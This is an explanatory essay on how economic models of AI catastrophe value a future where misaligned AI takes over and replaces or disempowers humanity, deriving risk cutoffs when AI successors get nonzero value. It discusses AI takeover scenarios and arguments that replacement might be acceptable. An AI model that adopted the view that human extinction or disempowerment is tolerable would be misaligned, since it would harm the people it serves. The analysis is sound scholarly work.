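# The value of a world where AI replaces humanity in economic models of AI catastrophe

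## How economists weigh AI growth against catastrophe

Economic models of AI catastrophe compare what people stand to gain from advanced AI, chiefly much faster growth, with the chance that they lose everything. These models are usually used to find the highest probability of catastrophe at which going ahead is still worthwhile. This requires putting a value on each possible future, and economists usually assign zero to any future without living humans. A barren planet therefore gets the same score as a world in which humans have died out and AI systems carry on a civilization of their own. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether those two worlds deserve the same score, and the answer changes how much risk is acceptable in the model.

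The literature is young. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked when society should continue developing AI and when it should stop. Growiec and Prettner (2025) added dangers that arrive years after AI systems take control in *The Economics of p(doom)*, where p(doom) means the probability of an AI catastrophe. Jones (2025) examined spending on safety in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, and Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled competing firms that trade off speed against safety in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. These papers are numerical thought experiments, and Jones cautions that his results are neither predictions nor prescriptions in *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an account for general readers from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

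### The planner and what the planner adds up

Most of these models centre on a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who cares about everyone's welfare and picks the option with the highest expected total welfare. No such planner exists, and Growiec and Prettner think that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will probably make the real decision. They also think these people's public careers suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk. Competition can push in the same direction. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that in a large enough market, firms race to build human-level AI even when they expect that reaching it will leave them worse off. Economists use the planner as a benchmark, comparing such behaviour with a decision made on everyone's behalf.

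To add up welfare, the planner needs a measure of it. Economists call the measure flow utility, the welfare a person gets per unit of time, and they usually make it depend on consumption, meaning the goods and services a person uses. More consumption gives more welfare, but each extra dollar adds less than the one before. How quickly the extra dollars lose their value is the curvature of utility, written γ (Growiec and Prettner write θ). In Jones's version the flow utility of consumption c is

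u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

where ū is a constant large enough to make being alive better than being dead.

The formula puts a ceiling on welfare only when γ is above 1. At exactly 1, economists replace the fraction with a logarithm, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, without limit. At γ = 2 the formula becomes ū − 1/c. Each doubling then closes half of the remaining gap to ū, so even infinite wealth could not raise a person's flow utility above ū. In one of Jones's examples, the planner runs a one-in-three risk of human extinction for the sake of growth when γ is 1, and a risk of about 4 percent when γ is 2.

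The planner also discounts future welfare at a rate ρ, so welfare counts for less the further off it is. Growiec and Prettner try rates from 0.2 to 5 percent a year. A good year a century from now counts for about 82 percent of a good year today at the lowest rate and less than 1 percent at the highest. They give several motives for discounting, including impatience, people's fear of their own death or of human extinction, and views about fairness between generations. Discounting also solves a mathematical problem. Without it, a human future that never ends has infinite value, and the planner can't usefully compare two infinite sums. With it, a constant flow of welfare u that lasts forever adds up to u/ρ, which is finite.

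Since nobody knows which future will come about, the planner multiplies the value of each by its probability and adds the results to get expected welfare. This step is standard in economics. Under this method, a certain loss of a tenth of the population is as bad as a one-in-ten chance of losing everyone, because each person faces a 10 percent chance of dying in both cases. Jones acknowledges the common instinct that extinction is worse, and notes that a planner who shared it might tolerate less risk.

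### A gamble with three numbers

Suppose the discount rate is 1 percent and that, without advanced AI, humanity's welfare stays constant at 1 per year. The present value of that future is 100. If AI goes well and raises welfare to 1.25 per year, the future is worth 125. A ceiling on utility can keep the gain this small when people are already fairly comfortable, even if AI makes everyone many times richer. If AI goes badly and everyone dies, welfare is zero from then on and the future is worth 0.

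The planner can decline AI and keep 100 for certain, or deploy it and take the gamble. If δ is the probability of catastrophe, deploying is better when

(1−δ)·125 + δ·0 > 100,

which holds for any δ below 20 percent. At a 10 percent risk the gamble is worth 112.5 and the planner takes it. At 30 percent it is worth 87.5 and the planner declines. The 20 percent is the risk cutoff, written δ*, the highest probability of catastrophe at which the planner still chooses to deploy.

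The highest risk the planner would accept rises with the value of the good AI future. If that future were worth 110, the planner would accept a risk of up to about 9 percent; if it were worth 200, up to 50 percent. Much of the published work is devoted to finding a defensible figure for this value, by varying the growth rate, the curvature of the utility function and the discount rate, or by allowing AI to lengthen lives as well as raise incomes.

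In this simplified gamble, the planner has one chance to decide and knows the odds. A real government could wait while researchers made the technology safer, a possibility that Jones mentions but sets aside. Declining AI also carries danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that much of this literature treats stagnation as perfectly safe. They point out that if any risky technology already exists, faster progress can lower the total danger, because it brings protective inventions sooner and makes society rich enough to pay for safety. Their objection concerns the 100, but the 0 raises a separate difficulty that would remain even if economists agreed on everything else.

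### Three outcomes under one word

Papers in this field define catastrophe differently. In Jones's 2023 model, it means that every human dies. Growiec and Prettner use "AI doom" to cover both human extinction and the permanent disempowerment of people who survive, although their calculation of how much immediate risk to accept assumes that everyone dies. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, whether or not anybody dies. Gan avoids having to say how bad this would be by reporting the risk and the cost of safety separately, without converting one into the other. A planner who must trade one against the other has to make that judgment. Philosophers have not settled on a definition either. Greaves (2023) surveyed the possibilities in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* because it is not completely clear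 what the notion means.

For the question of value, what matters is who is left afterwards and who is in charge.

A large enough asteroid would leave a dead world, with no humans and no civilization to follow them. Everything that people or their descendants might have built would be lost.

If misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human flourishing, seized control and killed everyone, the AI systems would presumably still be running afterwards. Matthew Barnett (2026), who favours faster AI development, contrasts this outcome with an asteroid strike in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*. He argues that the AI systems would probably go on to build a civilization, which might in time spread through space as a human one might have done. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". Here, "replacement" means any future in which humans are extinct and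 AI systems carry on a civilization, and the "successor world" is the world that exists afterwards. Barnett describes the killing as an absolute disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but he claims that replacement differs in kind from the end of all intelligent life.

Humans might also survive but permanently lose control. This outcome, disempowerment, does not require mass death. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* separates the probability that misaligned AI takes over from the probability that everyone dies as a result, and holds that even a takeover people survived would probably make the future much less good. Disempowerment is hard to fit into the gamble because flow utility depends on consumption. A population that AI systems kept in comfort, with no say over anything, could score as well as a free one. An economist who thinks control matters has to add it to the formula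 separately or, as a shortcut, count the outcome as doom.

| Outcome | Humans | Civilization | Value in the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | alive | human | 100 |
| Good AI future | alive, richer | human, with AI | 125 |
| Dead world | extinct | none | 0 |
| Replacement | extinct | AI | 0 |
| Disempowerment | alive, without control | controlled by AI | depends on the model |

Both zeros in the table arise because the planner adds up only the welfare of living humans, and there are none after either an asteroid strike or an AI takeover that kills everyone. The total doesn't depend on what the AI systems do next, whether they have experiences, or how good or bad those experiences are.

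Outside economics, some standard definitions of existential catastrophe cover more than humans. *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes one that refers to the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, and another with a note that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to. Under such definitions, human extinction followed by a thriving society of AI descendants would be terrible for the people who died, but it might not count as an existential catastrophe, depending on what the descendants were like.

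### Convention or judgment

Setting the value of the dead world at 0 is partly a convention. Utility, like everyday temperature, has no natural zero, so a planner who added 1,000 to every value in the table would make the same decisions. The gamble would then yield either 1,125 or 1,000, the certain alternative would be worth 1,100, and the cutoff would still be 20 percent. Because only the differences between outcomes matter, an economist can assign the dead world a 0 without making a substantive claim.

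That defence does not justify also assigning zero to a world where AI replaces humanity. Changing the scale cannot make two equal values unequal, so a planner who gives this world the same value as the dead world assumes in the calculation that an entire civilization adds nothing. If the successor world were instead worth 50 on the same scale, the planner would accept a risk of up to one third rather than one fifth.

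An economist can value the successor world and still count the human deaths in full. People lose all of their 100 in either case, and the dispute is over whether to include anything else in the sum. An economist might have left AI systems out for simplicity, as models of trade or taxation leave out animals, without taking a view on what AI lives would be worth. Or the omission might reflect a considered view that only human welfare counts. Both reasons produce the same number, so we cannot tell from the number alone whether it is a technical convention or a judgment about the worth of AI civilizations.

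People who treat the value assigned to a world where AI replaces humanity as a judgment have given four kinds of answer. Some hold that zero is right, because AI systems would have no welfare or because a planner acting for humans should count only human welfare. Others hold that such a world could be worth as much as the human future or more, since it might contain at least as much of whatever makes a civilization valuable. Others give it a fraction of the human future's value, to reflect the chance that AI systems have no experiences or pursue things of little worth. Still others put it below zero, arguing that a civilization built by misaligned AI could contain more suffering than happiness and so be worse than a lifeless planet.

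## Why replacement by AI scores zero in published models

Economists who model AI catastrophe seldom try to value a world run by AI systems. That world's value of zero usually follows from an earlier choice made for another reason, such as how to scale utility or how to define a catastrophe. The choice differs from model to model, and so does the change needed to give that world its own value.

### Setting the utility of death to zero

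Most of this literature starts from Jones's model, which appeared as a working paper in 2023 and as a journal article, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024). The figures below come from the working paper.

Jones sets the utility of being dead to zero and calls this a free normalization, meaning that any other number would work as well. Life must then have positive utility for people to prefer it to death. Jones bases the size of that utility on estimates of how people trade money against risks to their own lives. For a 40-year-old American with 40 years left, a typical estimate of the value of life is about $10 million, or $250,000 a year, roughly six times the average American's annual consumption of $40,000. If consumption c is 1 today and the curvature γ is 2, flow utility is 7 − 1/c. A year of life today is then worth 6, and no amount of wealth could make it worth more than 7.

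The planner adds up utility over everyone alive and all future years. Jones uses an effective discount rate of 2 percent, made up of 1 point for impatience (net of births) and 1 point for deaths. A population that lived at the utility ceiling of 7 forever would be worth 7/0.02, or 350. People's actual utility falls short of the ceiling by 1/c, where c is consumption, so the shortfall shrinks as they get richer. Without advanced AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and the shortfall has a present value of 1/(0.02 + 0.02), or 25, which leaves 325. If AI raises growth to 10 percent, the present value of the shortfall drops to 1/(0.02 + 0.10), or about 8.3, which leaves 341.7.

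Adopting AI also brings a one-off probability δ that every human dies. The planner deploys it if

U(no AI) < (1−δ) · U(AI),

so the risk cutoff is

δ* = 1 − U(no AI) / U(AI) = 1 − 325/341.7 ≈ 4.9 percent.

The same steps give Jones's cutoffs for other assumptions.

| Curvature γ | Yearly mortality with AI | Value without AI | Value with AI | Value after catastrophe | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
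| 1.01 | 1% | 349.5 | 538.1 | 0 | 35% |
| 2 | 1% | 325.0 | 341.7 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 3 | 1% | 316.7 | 322.7 | 0 | 1.9% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 325.0 | 458.0 | 0 | 29% |

At γ = 2, even infinite consumption would raise the cutoff only to 7.1 percent, because it could add at most the missing 25 units. Halving mortality raises it far more, because it doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200 and the planner counts every extra year in full. Jones describes longer lives as "in the same units" as extinction risk, because both change how many people are alive.

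The catastrophe has no term in the deployment rule, because the planner multiplies its probability by zero.

When one person is choosing between life and death, setting the value of death to zero doesn't affect the analysis, because the evidence determines only the difference in value between being alive and being dead.

But someone who turns down a dangerous job is comparing their own life with their own death, and everyone else carries on either way. The $10 million therefore measures how much people will pay to avoid dying themselves, not what a world without humans would be worth.

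Jones values an outcome by adding up the welfare of living humans. On a barren planet that total is zero, which is hard to dispute because no one is left to have any welfare. After an AI takeover, however, there may be AI minds with welfare of their own, and setting the utility of dead humans to zero doesn't settle what those minds add to the total. In Jones's formula they add nothing, because the population changes only through human births and deaths. Leaving them out amounts to claiming that either AI systems have no welfare or their welfare doesn't matter.

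Jones at least leaves AI systems out of both branches of the gamble. If AI goes well, the planner counts its effects on human consumption and lifespans but gives no weight to the AI systems themselves. This consistency makes it easier to read the omission as a simplification.

### Adding up only human welfare

Growiec and Prettner state the restriction openly. In the April 2026 revision of their paper they assess each future from what they call a "human-centric" perspective, and the planner maximizes

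∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) u(C(t)) M(t) dt,

where C is human consumption and M(t) is the probability that humanity is still alive at time t. They then describe five ways in which an AI takeover could go wrong. In the first, the AI does not care about humans at all, and it maximizes

∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) u(C†(t)) dt,

where C† is some other good. Their example is the philosophers' cartoon of an AI that wants only paperclips. The AI diverts all energy and materials to C†, humans can no longer feed themselves, M(t) is zero from the moment of takeover, and the outcome scores zero.

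The two integrals have the same utility function, discount rate and kind of resource limit, and differ only in the good. If the AI economy grew by 30 percent a year, the second integral could become large while the first stayed at zero.

The second integral describes what the AI pursues. This doesn't imply that the AI's world contains welfare, because a system can pursue something without enjoying it, as a chess program pursues checkmate. Growiec and Prettner stress that their scenario requires only a conflict of goals, not consciousness or hostility on the AI's part. Even if the AI systems were conscious and enjoyed C† as much as people enjoy food and music, M(t) would still be zero, and so would the score.

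To find the tolerable risk, Growiec and Prettner compare a future without an AI takeover with the gamble

(1−p₃) · W_A + p₃ · 0,

where p₃ is the probability that the AI is misaligned and W_A is the value of a future run by a well-aligned one. With a discount rate of 3 percent, growth of 30 percent a year and a curvature of 1.5, their table puts the highest acceptable p₃ at 0.0028, which is 0.28 percent. Their text gives this result as "0.0028%", but that is a slip in converting the decimal.

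Even the correct figure is far below Jones's cutoffs. The treatment of AI successors cannot explain the gap, since both papers give them zero value. Much of the gap comes from where each paper places death on the scale of human welfare. Jones infers this from the value people put on their lives. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their published cutoffs imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. At a curvature of 1.5, people would already have more than 99 percent of the highest possible flow utility, so faster growth could add almost nothing. A year of life would be worth roughly 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's calibration and about 4 for the present day in a simulation by Trammell and Aschenbrenner. The number assigned to death is arbitrary, but the difference in utility between death and ordinary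 life is an empirical matter and can change the cutoff by a factor of ten or more.

Growiec and Prettner handle later catastrophes in the same human-centric way. Suppose an AI takes over, runs a booming economy for the benefit of humans, and then humans die out in year T. The planner adds up welfare until year T and leaves out anything the AI economy does afterwards. Under the same assumptions as before, the planner accepts this bargain only if humans last at least 196 years.

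These papers discuss at length how to combine the welfare of different people. A planner might care about total welfare, average welfare, or only the welfare of whoever is worst off. Growiec and Prettner give a general formula that covers all three, with one parameter for aversion to inequality and another for the weight on population size, but none for the weight on beings who are not human.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, include one. Their paper concerns AI agents that do work which humans cannot afford to check. Some of this activity uses up real resources while failing to deliver what people wanted, and they call its volume X_A. Total welfare in their model is

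W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−rt) [U(C_Y) + λ · V(X_A)] dt,

where r is the discount rate, C_Y is human consumption, V is the utility of the agents' activity, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. They call λ = 0 the "Parasite View". On this view AI is a tool, and whatever misaligned agents consume is pure waste. They call λ = 1 the "Successor View", on which the agents are humanity's descendants and the same resources are an inheritance. Human consumption could then fall to zero without making the total worse, provided that V(X_A) were high enough.

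Catalini and colleagues do not choose between the two views. They describe λ as a philosophical parameter and hope that improving human abilities will make the choice unnecessary. To value the successor world, an economist who sets λ to 1 would still have to say how much welfare, if any, the agents' activity contains, because the paper leaves V unspecified. But the formula does make explicit an assumption that other models leave implicit. Growiec and Prettner's first failure mode corresponds to λ = 0, but their model has no parameter that a reader who disagrees could change.

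Models of AI catastrophe still commonly count only human welfare. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), AI agents make their own choices and divert some of the capacity that investors install. The planner counts only the utility of human households, which a small coordinated cut in AI capacity can raise, and ignores anything the agents gain by diverting capacity. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) criticizes catastrophe models on other grounds, arguing that an objective made up only of consumption, utility or survival leaves out much of what would make human life good once AI can do most work. An economist could add everything humans care about to the objective and still assign zero to a world where AI has replaced humanity, because the objective would still count only humans.

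The restriction to humans can also enter through the discount rate, where it is harder to spot. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) adds up the welfare of everyone ever born and sets the population to zero in every period after extinction. The planner's discount rate therefore includes the yearly risk of human extinction. If that risk is 1 percent, a good year next year counts 0.99 times as much as a good year now, because there is a 1 percent chance that no humans will be alive to enjoy it.

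This is reasonable when extinction would leave a dead world. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, for example, allow their discount rate to include natural extinction risks, and an asteroid would be unlikely to leave AI systems running. But if the extinction risk comes from AI, the same adjustment assigns zero value to every future in which AI systems outlive humanity. A reader who sees only "ρ = 2 percent" can't tell whether the figure includes such an adjustment.

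### Defining catastrophe as a total loss

Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the value zero by definition. In the December 2024 draft of their paper, "existential risk" covers human extinction and any other event that would eliminate human welfare as completely and permanently. The slides for a talk they gave a month later describe an existential catastrophe as one that kills everyone or "similarly, permanently sets global welfare to ∼0". The word "similarly" implies that killing everyone is one way of reducing the world's welfare to about zero. That is true of an asteroid, but it is true of an AI takeover only if the AI systems left behind have no welfare, or if "global" means "human".

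The definition covers very different dangers, including nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI, so the model can combine them into a single yearly probability of catastrophe. In an illustrative simulation, this probability is about 0.1 percent today. It rises for a while, then falls as people grow rich enough to buy more safety. The chance that a catastrophe ever happens is about 35 percent. Adding the dangers together makes sense if each would destroy the same amount of value. But a nuclear war that killed everyone would probably leave a dead world, whereas an AI takeover might leave a civilization. The combined probability does not show how much of the 35 percent comes from each danger.

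Some of the results do not depend on what a catastrophe destroys. The simplest model is used to determine whether faster technological progress makes catastrophe more or less likely over the whole of the future, which requires only probabilities. Value matters once a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety. Under the best policy, the value of the consumption given up for slightly more safety equals the resulting fall in the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the value of civilization. The planner uses civilization's full value because, by definition, nothing of value remains after a catastrophe. If something did remain and the planner valued it, the loss would be smaller and the planner would give up less consumption to prevent the catastrophe.

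Trammell and Aschenbrenner refer readers to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord for the concept of existential risk, but both define it in a way that can leave room for successors. Bostrom's definition refers to intelligent life from Earth, and it also covers any permanent and drastic loss of that life's potential to develop in desirable ways. Ord defines existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", and he adds a note extending "humanity" to new kinds of moral agents. Growiec and Prettner quote Ord's definition without the note, so a reader would naturally take "humanity" to mean the human species.

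The definitions give different verdicts on the same event.

| Outcome | Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Bostrom | Ord, with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead world | catastrophe | catastrophe | catastrophe |
| Replacement by a flourishing AI civilization | catastrophe | perhaps not | perhaps not, if the AIs are moral agents |
| Replacement by AIs that achieve nothing of worth | catastrophe | catastrophe | catastrophe |
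| Humans comfortable but permanently without control | not a catastrophe if welfare stays high | catastrophe if their potential is lost | catastrophe if their potential is lost |

Neither Bostrom's definition nor Ord's makes replacement a good outcome, and a planner who used either one would still have to assign replacement a value to evaluate the gamble. Ord's note also sets a condition of moral agency, the ability to act for moral reasons, which is different from having welfare. An AI system might, like many animals, have pleasant or painful experiences without being able to act for moral reasons, or it might reason well about ethics and feel nothing. A planner who adds up welfare would want to know whether the system has such experiences.

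The narrower definition is more practical because researchers can tell whether humans are extinct, but they have no agreed test for whether a civilization has fulfilled its potential. It is a sensible choice for a paper about how faster growth affects human survival. It becomes a problem when an economist takes a probability of extinction from such a paper and multiplies it by the loss of all value.

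### Counting digital minds only if AI goes well

Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* does include non-biological minds in the sum. The post summarizes Jones's model for non-economists and extends it for effective altruists (the "EAs" of the title), who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible.

In the simpler of Jones's two models, the planner runs a powerful AI for T years and then switches it off. Each year of use raises consumption by a proportion g and carries an extinction risk δ. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth g/δ years of consumption, which is ten years if growth is 10 percent and the yearly risk is 1 percent. At γ = 2, the planner reaches that point after about four and a half years, having accepted a total extinction risk of about 4 percent.

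Houlden then supposes that AI also increases the population at a yearly rate n. It might do so through better medicine, by opening other planets to settlement, or by creating "digital minds", which are minds that run on computers. Expected welfare becomes

e^(−δT) · N₀e^(nT) · u(c₀e^(gT)) / ρ,

where N₀ and c₀ are the population and consumption per person at the start. The first two factors combine into e^(−(δ−n)T), so population growth cancels extinction risk point for point, and the planner now stops when a year of life is worth g/(δ−n).

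If n is half a percent, the planner stops when a year of life is worth 20 years of consumption instead of ten. At γ = 2 this takes about 11 years, and the total extinction risk rises from about 4 percent to more than 10. The population ends up only about 6 percent larger. If n is 1 percent or more, the planner never has a reason to stop, because another year always leaves expected welfare at least as high. The chance that humanity survives then shrinks towards zero while expected total welfare keeps growing. Houlden notes a similar, well-known problem, in which a planner who maximizes expected welfare repeatedly accepts a fifty-fifty gamble between extinction and slightly more than doubling the total.

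Computers can copy software quickly, so a growth rate above 1 percent a year would not be surprising for digital minds. In the formula, each digital mind counts as much as a human with the same consumption. But if the gamble fails and everyone dies, total welfare is zero, even if the world is full of digital minds. Houlden does not discuss minds that take over, and they are assigned zero value only because of how the model treats extinction. Identical digital minds can therefore count as much as people in one future and for nothing in another.

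The problem does not arise for medicine or space settlement, because the extra people in those examples are human and would die with everyone else. The different treatment of digital minds needs a reason, and an economist could give several.

A value of zero would be correct if the catastrophe destroyed the digital minds too. This could happen if an AI helped someone start a war that wrecked power stations and data centres, or if the surviving machines could not maintain themselves. That justification does not apply to a takeover by systems capable enough to run an economy without people.

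The minds in the two futures might also be very different. People who created digital minds deliberately could design them to have good lives. A misaligned AI pursuing maximum output might have no reason to create anything that could feel. This is a plausible reason to give the minds in a successor world less weight. But to justify a weight of exactly zero, an economist would need to be certain that none of them had any welfare, or believe that the good and bad in their lives cancelled out. Otherwise the expected value would be nonzero, and possibly negative.

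Finally, the planner might care how digital minds are related to humanity. Some could be copies of particular people, and others could be newcomers whom humans chose to create and live alongside. A planner acting for a community can consistently count its members, including new ones, and leave out a group that destroyed it. But Houlden attributes the large effect of population growth to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the largest sum of welfare, whoever enjoys it. A planner who excludes minds because of their origin rejects that view, and would need another reason to treat extra digital minds as a benefit that can offset the risk of human extinction.

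An economist who finds none of these reasons convincing can treat digital minds consistently in two ways. One is to assign a value to the minds in the successor world, which requires estimating how many there would be and what their lives would be like. The other is to stop counting digital minds in the good future. If all the extra population in the example above was digital, leaving it out would bring the acceptable risk back down from more than 10 percent to about 4 percent.

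## How the tolerable risk changes when successors have a value

An economist can give the successor world a value without rebuilding the model. Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, wrote Jones's models in a general form with separate utilities for the world after a catastrophe and the world without one. (The slides are dated 2023 but respond to Jones's 2025 paper on safety spending.) Jones's original AI model is the case in which utility after a catastrophe is zero. Lashkari asked whether some existential catastrophes might not end in death, but did not assign a numerical value to any of them or to an AI civilization.

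The formulas and figures below extend the published models by including a value for successors. Neither Jones nor Growiec and Prettner reported these results.

### A number in place of the zero

Let U₀ be the value of the human future without advanced AI, U₁ the value of the future in which AI goes well, and V the value of the successor world. If δ is the probability of catastrophe, the planner deploys AI when

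(1−δ)·U₁ + δ·V > U₀.

Collecting the terms in δ gives δ·(U₁−V) < U₁−U₀. As long as the successor world is worth less than the good AI future, U₁−V is positive and the planner can divide by it. The risk cutoff is then

δ* = (U₁−U₀) / (U₁−V).

When V is zero, this reduces to the baseline cutoff δ₀ = 1 − U₀/U₁, which is the rule in the published models.

In the earlier example, with values of 100 and 125, a successor world worth 50 raises the cutoff from 20 percent to 25/75, or 33 percent. A successor world so full of suffering that it is worth −100 lowers the cutoff to 25/225, or 11 percent.

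Papers usually report cutoffs rather than the underlying values. It therefore helps to rewrite the formula with the successor ratio r = V/U₀, the value of the successor world as a share of the human future without advanced AI:

δ* = δ₀ / (1 − r(1−δ₀)).

With this version, anyone who knows a paper's published cutoff can work out what it would become for any value of r.

The ratio makes sense only if extinction is worth zero, because adding 1,000 to every outcome would turn a ratio of 50/100 into 1,050/1,100. The choice of zero caused a problem in a blog post, *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024). Harsimony assumed that successful AI would double population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, perhaps because AI systems came to count as people, and still valued a catastrophe at zero. The cutoff rose from 30 percent to 52 percent when the planner added up everyone's welfare,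 and to 36 percent when value grew only with the logarithm of population. But to get the 36 percent, harsimony set today's population to 1, which has a logarithm of 0, so the people now alive counted for nothing and only later growth had value. Harsimony argues that shifting a utility function changes nothing, but this is true only if the value of extinction shifts by the same amount.

harsimony's third version gave even less weight to extra people, and the cutoff fell to 8 percent. A successor world might contain far more minds than there are humans today, so its value also depends heavily on how the planner treats numbers. Adding up welfare, as most of these models do, makes two minds that are each half as well off equal to one.

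### Small credits and near parity

The table applies the formula to three published cutoffs. Growiec and Prettner's is 0.28 percent. Jones's two, both at a curvature of 2, are 4.9 percent if AI only speeds up growth and 29 percent if it also halves mortality.

| Successor ratio r | Baseline cutoff 0.28% | Baseline cutoff 4.9% | Baseline cutoff 29% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.03% | 0.5% | 3.6% |
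| −1 | 0.14% | 2.5% | 17% |
| 0 | 0.28% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 0.56% | 9.3% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 2.7% | 34% | 80% |
| 0.99 | 22% | 84% | 98% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the middle column, assigning the successor world half the value of the human future raises the tolerable risk by less than five percentage points, while increasing that share from 0.9 to 0.99 raises it by 50 points.

The reason is easier to see in terms of odds. At the cutoff, the expected gain from success equals the expected loss from catastrophe:

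(1−δ*)·(U₁−U₀) = δ*·(U₀−V).

The highest acceptable odds of catastrophe are therefore the gain divided by the loss. Valuing the successors leaves the gain unchanged but reduces the loss from U₀ to (1−r)·U₀, so it multiplies the acceptable odds by 1/(1−r). A ratio r of 0.5 doubles the odds, 0.9 multiplies them by ten, and 0.99 by a hundred. In Jones's case the odds start at about 1 to 19.5, so doubling them still leaves a small probability.

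The planner accepts a fifty-fifty gamble if the loss is no bigger than the gain. With faster growth alone, the gain in Jones's model is only about 5 percent of U₀, so the ratio must be at least 0.95. If AI also doubles life expectancy, the gain is much larger and a ratio of 0.59 is enough. In Growiec and Prettner's calibration, where people are already close to the highest possible utility, the ratio must be at least 0.997.

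Two people who both think an AI civilization would be nearly as good as a human one can therefore disagree about policy more than one person who thinks it would be worthless and another who thinks it would be half as good. Nobody can measure the worth of a civilization to within a few percent. An economist can say something useful about the cutoff without settling the ethics if the plausible values of r lie between 0 and 0.5, but not if they lie close to 1, because the cutoff could then be almost anything.

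Negative values cause no such abrupt change in the tolerable risk. A ratio of −1 halves the acceptable odds, and a ratio of −10 divides them by 11. However bad the successor world is, the planner still accepts a small enough risk of it, as long as its value is finite.

A planner who is unsure about V should average its possible values and then calculate one cutoff. Suppose the successor world is equally likely to be worth nothing or as much as the human future. The average ratio r is then 0.5, and the cutoff in the middle column is 9.3 percent. Averaging the separate cutoffs of 4.9 and 100 percent would instead give 52 percent. If r has a 90 percent chance of being 1 and a 10 percent chance of being −10, its average is −0.1 and the cutoff is 4.5 percent. This is slightly below the 4.9 percent cutoff for a planner who ignores the successors, even though they would probably be worth as much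 as humanity.

The chance that no successors survive affects the average in the same way. If half of all AI catastrophes would leave a dead world, a successor world with a ratio of 0.9 contributes only 0.45 to the average, and the cutoff drops from 34 percent to about 9 percent.

The formula also applies to catastrophes that do not kill anyone. If AI systems took control but kept everyone at today's level of consumption forever, that future would be worth 6/0.02, or 300, in Jones's calibration, compared with 325 for the human future without advanced AI. The ratio is 0.92, so a planner who considers only consumption would accept up to a 40 percent chance of permanent human disempowerment in return for faster growth.

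### Two thresholds

If the successor world is worth exactly as much as the human future without advanced AI, deploying AI can't leave the planner worse off. In the example with values of 100 and 125, a successor world worth 100 gives deployment an expected value above 100 at any risk below 100 percent. At a 99 percent risk, the expected value is 100.25. If the successor world is worth 110, the formula gives a cutoff of 167 percent. No probability is that high, so the planner deploys AI even if replacement is certain.

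This planner still prefers a safer system to a more dangerous one. With a successor world worth 110, deployment is worth 123.5 at a 10 percent risk and 111.5 at a 90 percent risk. But the planner would choose even the more dangerous system over having no advanced AI.

The preference for safety disappears when V reaches U₁, the value of the good AI future. Above that point, the planner prefers replacement to success. If the successor world is worth 150, deployment is worth 127.5 at a 10 percent risk and 147.5 at a 90 percent risk, so a more dangerous system is better. The planner deploys at every level of risk, even though the formula gives a cutoff of −100 percent. Because U₁−V is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, and the cutoff becomes a minimum risk for deployment instead of a maximum.

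The two thresholds can lie close together. Replacement becomes tolerable at any risk when r reaches 1, and preferable to success when r passes U₁/U₀. This ratio is 1.25 in the simple example, 1.41 in Jones's case with longer lives, and only 1.05 in the case with faster growth alone, where even infinite consumption would raise it to at most 1.08. A ceiling on utility limits what AI can do for people, which makes the planner cautious when successors count for nothing but also makes human success easy to surpass when successors count for a lot. As many AI minds as there are people, each living at the utility ceiling of 7 from the start, would be worth 350, compared with 341.7 for human success.

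These comparisons leave AI welfare out of the good AI future, but a planner who counts it after a catastrophe has the same reason to count it after a success. Suppose AI welfare is worth 50 in both outcomes of the simple example. Success is then worth 175 and replacement 50, so the cutoff is 75/125, or 60 percent. Counting AI welfare only after a catastrophe gives a cutoff of 33 percent. Counting it in both outcomes makes deployment more attractive, but the value of success still exceeds that of replacement by the full value of the human lives.

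Replacement can then be worth more than success only if removing humans makes room for AI welfare worth more than the human lives lost. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a polemic against utilitarians at AI companies, argues that if AI systems could get far more pleasure from each unit of energy than people can, total utilitarianism would recommend giving the AI systems everything and leaving humans with nothing.

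The essay also describes a compromise that the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have discussed, in which digital minds receive 99.99 percent of resources and humans keep 0.01 percent. If AI welfare is proportional to resources, this shared future has only one ten-thousandth less AI welfare than replacement. Replacement would then be better only if it were worth more than 10,000 times as much as the human part of the shared future. AI Frontiers argues, however, that nobody can control outcomes so precisely, and that some utilitarians would risk human extinction rather than forgo a vast amount of AI welfare.

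That danger arises well before V is high enough for the planner to prefer replacement to success. Once V exceeds U₀, a planner choosing between a risky AI and no advanced AI will accept any risk of extinction, even if a future shared with humans would be better still.

### Letting the AI run for a limited time

The same change can apply to Jones's simpler model, in which the planner runs a dangerous AI for T years and then switches it off. While the AI runs, growth is at rate g and the yearly risk is δ. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once.

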